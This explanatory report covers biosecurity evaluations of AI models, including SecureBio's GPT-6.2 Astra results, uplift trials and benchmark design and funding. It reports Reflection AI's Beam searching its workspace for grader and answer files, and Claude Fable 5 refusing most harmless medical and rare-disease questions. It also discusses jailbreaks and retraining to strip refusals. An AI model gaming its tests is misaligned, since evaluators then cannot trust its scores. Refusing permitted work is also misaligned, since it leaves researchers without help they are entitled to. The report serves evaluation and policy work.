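SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release and published a summary on 2 December 2026. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. The table compares the results with SecureBio's results for two earlier models. ReproBAIT tests whether an AI agent can rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers. A score of 100% means that the rebuilt tools match the published performance. The screening test measures whether an agent could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

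| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 54% | 57.8% | About 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | Modestly higher |
| World-Class Biology (specialised knowledge) | 67.6% | 61.6% | Lower |
| ReproBAIT | 69% | 83% | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Screening test | 72.6% | 72.8% | 69.8% |

Across the three models, scores rose steadily on the Virology Capabilities Test but fell on World-Class Biology. The newest model also did worse than its predecessor on SecureBio's molecular biology test. These results are a good reason not to treat any one benchmark as a measure of overall biological ability, and they suggest that the rise in virology scores during 2026 was not part of a general improvement in biology.

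SecureBio's most important finding concerned the model's refusals rather than its ability. It tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. On the screening test, this version refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

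The gap mattered because the filters and the model's own refusals are meant to back each other up. If the filters miss 1 harmful request in 100 and the model fails to refuse 1 in 50, then 1 in 5,000 gets through both, assuming the misses are independent. If the model almost never refuses, about 1 in 100 gets through, and almost nothing stops a user whose filters OpenAI has switched off. A good jailbreak might defeat both layers, so refusals probably add less protection than this example suggests.

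SecureBio had four days between receiving the model and delivering its preliminary findings. In that time it ran benchmarks and discovered a missing safeguard, leaving OpenAI time to fix the problem before the release on 17 November. Four days was far too short for a trial with people in a laboratory, which is partly why developers rely so heavily on benchmarks when deciding whether to release a model.

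### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic also runs trials that fall between benchmarks and laboratory work, in which people write plans with or without a model and experts grade them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, it reported trials in which 33 biologists with doctorates worked on virology protocols and on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. People with the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for people who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

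This is some of the strongest evidence that models help trained people, at least on paper, but the sample is small. Even if the 33 people had been split into just two groups, each would have had only 16 or 17 members.

A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that ruins it, so plans can have a high average mark and still be judged unviable. A rise from 0.37 to 0.64 could mean that plans are much closer to working, or that they are more complete but contain the same fatal mistakes. A safety evaluator can learn more from the number of critical errors in each plan than from the average mark.

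Critical errors are also less reassuring in a specialist's plan than in a novice's, because a specialist is more likely to correct them in the lab. No plan was judged viable, which shows that the model did not supply a finished recipe. But the trial ended when the participants handed in their plans, so it did not test how much work a specialist would need to fix a plan.

Anthropic had earlier reported that biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet at planning the reconstruction of a virus. The ratio for Mythos Preview is lower, about 1.7, but this doesn't show that the newer model helps less, because the tasks differed and the scoring limits the ratio. The highest possible score is 1, so people who score 0.37 without a model can't improve by more than a factor of 2.7.

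Google DeepMind also relies on more than test scores. Its model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash lists the LABBench2 result among the model's abilities, as a selling point. Its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro described the hazard in words, concluding that the model offered accurate and sometimes actionable information, but generally not in enough detail to significantly help people with low to medium resources. This judgement addresses the framework's question more directly than a percentage would, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

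### When is "no worse than what is public" a good argument?

Before releasing Code World Model for anyone to download, Meta asked whether it was more dangerous than Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, which people could already download. Meta found that Code World Model performed at or below their level across its chemical and biological tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe.

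This comparison included BioLP-bench, on which none of the four models scored above 25%. A company using a fixed threshold would have to decide whether 25% is a dangerous score. Meta's method doesn't require this decision, which is an advantage when nobody knows what score would be dangerous. But it would also have allowed the release if all four models had scored 90%.

The argument is sound when people can get the other models just as easily, can use them for the same purposes, and will still have them if the new model is never released. Meta's comparison meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Stronger downloadable models have also come out since the ones Meta chose, which further supports its conclusion.

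Two models with equal scores can still pose different risks. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. The smaller model runs on cheaper equipment, so it may reach people who could not run the larger one. Two models can also be more useful together. If each answers a different 25% of the questions correctly, someone who can tell which answers are right could get up to 50% by using both.

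A bigger gap in Meta's case is that the company did not test the effects of retraining. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further to remove its refusals or teach it more biology. Meta did not test this because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But such a user could download a version that someone else had retrained for fun and posted online. Models with the same score today might respond very differently to retraining, and Meta says it intends to test for this in future.

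The argument that a new model adds little risk because a public model scores as well fails when the public model has protections that the new one lacks. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but OpenAI can tighten the filters on public use or close a user's account. A downloadable model with the same score would give people a capability they can't now use without those controls.

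Judging each model by how much it adds to existing ones can also fail gradually. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, every developer can fairly say that its own release makes little difference. After ten releases the score has risen by 20 points, and no one has had to decide whether that increase was acceptable. A fixed threshold prevents this if someone is willing to set one.

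### What precaution costs researchers

The main objection to precautionary safeguards is that most of the people they stop are doing nothing wrong. For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 biology requests is harmful, and a very accurate filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

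Because filters respond to subject matter, the harmless requests they block come mostly from people who work with viruses and other pathogens, including those developing vaccines and studying outbreaks. Turner's trouble in getting models to check a review of biosecurity tests is a mild example. A blocked request sets a scientist back much more when no human specialist is available, and high troubleshooting scores suggest that a model's help with such problems is now worth having.

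Developers reply that an epidemic could do so much damage that a small reduction in its probability justifies a lot of inconvenience, and that they can give researchers another way to get access. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users. It also offers life scientists the GPT-Rosalind series through trust-based access. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High, the same as the general model it is based on, and says it does better than that model on beneficial biology tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% on GeneBench, a test of long analyses of genetic data. The difference is small, so the main attraction for many scientists may be that they can ask questions the general model restricts.

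Trusted access answers the objection well for researchers at large universities or companies, who can easily prove who they are. It does less for students, independent scientists and small laboratories in countries where the developer has few contacts, even though they often have no experienced colleague to ask. It also places the fewest restrictions on trained people with access to laboratories, whom a model is most likely to help get results. A developer that accepts the case for worrying about experts therefore has to keep monitoring its trusted users after granting them access.

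The burden of these precautions on researchers would be easier to judge if developers published how many legitimate and how many harmful biology requests their filters block. In discussing cybersecurity, OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-5.6 safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The same option would work for a biologist's routine questions but fail on hard ones, where the weaker model is more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer.

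## Can one test serve both scientists and safety evaluators?

One set of questions can serve both groups, but they need different results from it. A model's overall score on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for example, would not quite meet the needs of either a scientist choosing an assistant or an evaluator judging a release.

| | Scientist | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | The released one, with safeguards on | One with safeguards removed |
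| Attempts | One or a few | As many as a determined user could make |
| Most useful result | How often answers are right, and how easy the wrong ones are to see | The best result a user could obtain |
| Cost | Money and time per usable answer | Whether a determined user could afford it |
| What a refusal means | No help with the work | A safeguard worked, if the request was harmful |

### Typical and best-case performance

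Suppose a model gets a hard troubleshooting question right on 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. A scientist who asks once should plan around the 30%, while a safety evaluator has to consider the 97%.

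The higher figure matters only if the user can tell which answer is right. Someone who picks one of the ten at random still has a 30% chance. Suppose instead that users keep asking until an answer convinces them, that right answers always do, and that wrong answers do a share *f* of the time. Then

chance that the accepted answer is right = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

A specialist who accepts 20% of the wrong answers would end up with a correct answer 68% of the time, while a novice who accepts 80% of them would do so only 35% of the time, hardly better than asking once.

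Users who can't judge an answer by reading it may be able to try it out. If each answer has a 30% chance of working, they would need 3.3 tries on average. That takes little time if each try means running a short program, but nearly seven weeks if each try is a two-week experiment.

GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed the same cloning tasks, which showed that real attempts are not independent. Evaluators should therefore measure the benefit of extra attempts instead of calculating it. Reflection AI ran its model, Beam, three times on each problem in two computer-based biology tasks. On the first, Beam passed 82.1% of single attempts and solved all ten problems at least once. On the second, it averaged 27.9% across all attempts and 51.6% when only its best attempt on each problem counted. Using the best attempts instead of the overall average moved Beam from eleventh to fifth among 13 models.

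A program checked answers to the first task against fixed rules, and a user with similar software could pick out the good ones. A panel of three models graded answers to the second task with a scoring guide that users would not have. The 51.6% is therefore closer to an upper limit.

Scores vary between people as well as between answers. Reflection AI asked 20 novices to spend five hours writing a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used another downloadable model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

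The median user in both groups made no progress, which is what a person choosing a tool would want to know. A safety evaluator can't set aside the one high score, because even a rare result could recur among the many users of a widely available model. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because it had no group without a model, so it's also unknown whether the high scorer needed Kimi K3.

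For typical use, LAB-Bench already has a better measure than the share of right answers. In Rodriques's test, a model can choose "insufficient information" instead of guessing. The scoring then separates coverage, the share of questions the model tries to answer, from precision, the share of those answers that are right:

accuracy = coverage × precision.

Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 48 right, while another answers only 60 and also gets 48 right. Both have an accuracy of 48%, but the first gives 52 wrong answers and the second gives 12. A scientist would much prefer the second. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a user could get from each model might see little difference between them, particularly if the user can check the answers.

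### How should a refusal count?

Choosing "insufficient information" indicates that a model can't answer the question, but a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly. Scoring refusals as zero can therefore understate its ability.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. On 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. But Fable 5 refused 222 of the questions and got 96.6% of the others right. The 79.7% score makes it look worse at medicine than its predecessors, although refusals caused most of the gap.

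Leaving refusals out can mislead too, because it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. A safer method is to report a range:

lowest possible ability = right answers / all questions

highest possible ability = (right answers + refusals) / all questions.

For Fable 5 the range is 79.7% to 97.2%. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, so most of the refused questions were easy, and the true figure is probably near the top of the range.

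Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, so its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt, and the model answered 104 of them. It ranked the correct disease first in 39.4% of those 104, compared with at most 27.7% for the other models on the whole test. The 104 cases may have been easier than the rest, so the result only hints at strong ability.

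None of these questions asked for anything dangerous, so to a doctor or scientist the refusals were failures. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on interviews in which experts said that safeguards often restrict beneficial work.

For a safety evaluator, refusing is a success only when the request is harmful. *BioTIER* therefore has two sets of prompts, 398 that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused 64.6% of the first set and answered 97.2% of the second. Its refusal rate over both sets together is about 48%. A model that refused prompts at random could get the same combined rate, so that figure doesn't show how often Beam refuses harmful requests or answers acceptable ones.

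*RefusalBench* (2026), which argues that refusal rates misrank models, groups its prompts in sets of three that pose the same kind of task and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class. If a model helps with one prompt in a set and refuses another, the perceived risk is a more likely reason than the wording.

Repeated attempts matter for refusals as well. *BioTIER* tested 52 models ten times on each prompt and averaged the results. An average refusal rate of 90% could mean that a model always refuses 90% of the prompts and always answers the rest, or that it refuses every prompt nine times in ten. In the second case, someone who repeated one harmful request ten times would get at least one answer about 65% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

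That answer might still be wrong. *BioTIER* records whether the model supplied what the user asked for, but doesn't check whether the answer is correct. An evaluator needs to measure both, because a model that answers every harmful question incorrectly has poor safeguards but may give an attacker little help.

### Which version of the model?

A clear report would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each version of a model. In this invented example, three versions of one model take the same 100 harmless questions.

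| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| Trusted access, for approved scientists | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| Safeguards removed | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Every version is right on 60% of the questions it answers, so the underlying ability is the same. A scientist should read the row for the version they can use, and a safety evaluator should start with the last row. The difference of 18 right answers between the first and last rows is part of the help that ordinary researchers lose because of the safeguards. To learn what the safeguards prevent, the evaluator would need a second table for harmful questions.

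Published scores often cover only one configuration of a model. According to NTI, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.4 on six of eleven LABBench2 tasks, but OpenAI offered it only through trusted access. A scientist without that access can't tell from this result how useful the public model would be to them. When a model has several layers of safeguards, a single score with "safeguards on" is also not enough, because it can hide a weakness in one layer. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals only because OpenAI had switched off the outer filters.

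How a person accesses the model can also matter. Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, would handle questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues sent their questions through Anthropic's programming interface, logged 1,945 refusals, and found no sign that Opus 4.8 had handled any of them, so a laboratory expecting its answer would have received none.

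For downloadable models, an evaluator should assume that a determined user can reach the last row.

### Public or private questions?

Anyone can download most of the questions in LABBench2, along with the code that Laurent and colleagues wrote to grade the answers. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, look for mistakes in the answer key and try the questions on a model before paying for it. But public questions can leak into training data or turn up in a web search, which raises scores without a gain in ability. Inflated scores may lead a scientist to buy a disappointing assistant or a safety evaluator to raise an unnecessary alarm.

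LAB-Bench tried to get the benefits of both public and private questions. The UK institute's public library has 1,967 of the benchmark's 2,457 questions, which leaves about 490 private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones before.

This method can detect smaller leaks when there are more private questions. For the whole test, a gap of more than about five percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. The public set has only 108 protocol questions, and if FutureHouse withheld a fifth of that category too, about 27 are private. The gap on protocol questions would then have to exceed about 20 points. The method could therefore miss a serious leak in the category most relevant to both laboratory help and biological risk.

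Outsiders can't check whether the answers to private questions are right, which matters because even reviewed benchmarks have had faulty answer keys. Testing a model on a developer's servers also means sending the questions there, so they lose some of their secrecy with use. Google DeepMind described a possible remedy in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such a system could keep the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator, but it would not show that the questions are good.

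Evaluators also have to keep the answers out of the test environment. Reflection AI found that Beam searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, but if the answers had been left there, the test would have measured its ability to find files instead of its skill in biology.

A reasonable arrangement is to publish ordinary laboratory questions, keep a large private set of the same kind, and replace the public ones as they leak. Questions that would themselves help someone do harm have to stay private, so independent reviewers with permission to see them would have to check them instead of the public.

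### Who should pay for the tests and run them?

Companies currently do much of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest on tests that developers run themselves or give to firms they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Independence is hard even for outside evaluators, because there are few experts. Laurent and colleagues disclose that one of LABBench2's authors is a scientific consultant for Anthropic, whose models the test ranks.

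One argument for having public bodies fund these tests is that no single company has much reason to pay for a test that mainly helps others. Good questions and expert baselines take a lot of specialists' time, but once somebody has paid for them, every developer, laboratory and government can use them. Shared questions would also make results easier to compare. Meta used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and Reflection AI used 107 from a later version, so their scores come from different sets of questions despite sharing a name.

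The UK AI Security Institute already supplies free testing software, Inspect, which *BioTIER*'s developers and Reflection AI both used. Automated graders would be a sensible next addition. Persaud and colleagues found that one seemed to match human experts, which would save a great deal of money, but they called for a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it. A public body could run that study once for everyone.

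In July 2026 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a programme to test AI models. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive data.

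NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In October, Scale AI released the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best models got about 67% right and usually answered even when they classified a question as dual use. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need their own unpublished tests because models learn the widely available ones.

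This benchmark separately measures ability, recognition of risk and willingness to answer, as a test for both scientists and safety evaluators should. However, it covers only chemistry, and its unpublished questions are of limited use to a chemist who wants to try out a model.

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. Congress would still have to appropriate any authorised money separately.

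METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so the US centre for AI safety's annual budget of $10 million would pay for about three such tests and leave little for staff or any other subject. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. Foundations fill some of the gap. The Hewlett Foundation awarded Turner and colleagues $3.4 million, about a third of the US centre's annual budget, to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

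A second objection is that sharing a test could spread hazardous information. A shared collection of questions about dangerous biology would be a target for thieves, and each organisation with access would add to the risk of a leak. This objection is much weaker for ordinary protocol questions, expert baselines and grading software, which make up most of what scientists need.

The hardest objection is that a government may want its companies to lead in AI and also want an honest account of what their models can do, and these aims can conflict. ABC News reports that the US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to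 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement it made after a lawsuit.

Public funding doesn't guarantee that scientists will see a test's results. Funding rules could help by requiring publication of scores for harmless tasks, along with the number of attempts, the refusals and the model version, while restricted reports cover hazardous tasks. Someone would still have to decide what action the restricted results should trigger. Experts interviewed by NTI warned that evaluations can't guide policy until governments or developers decide how much risk they will accept.
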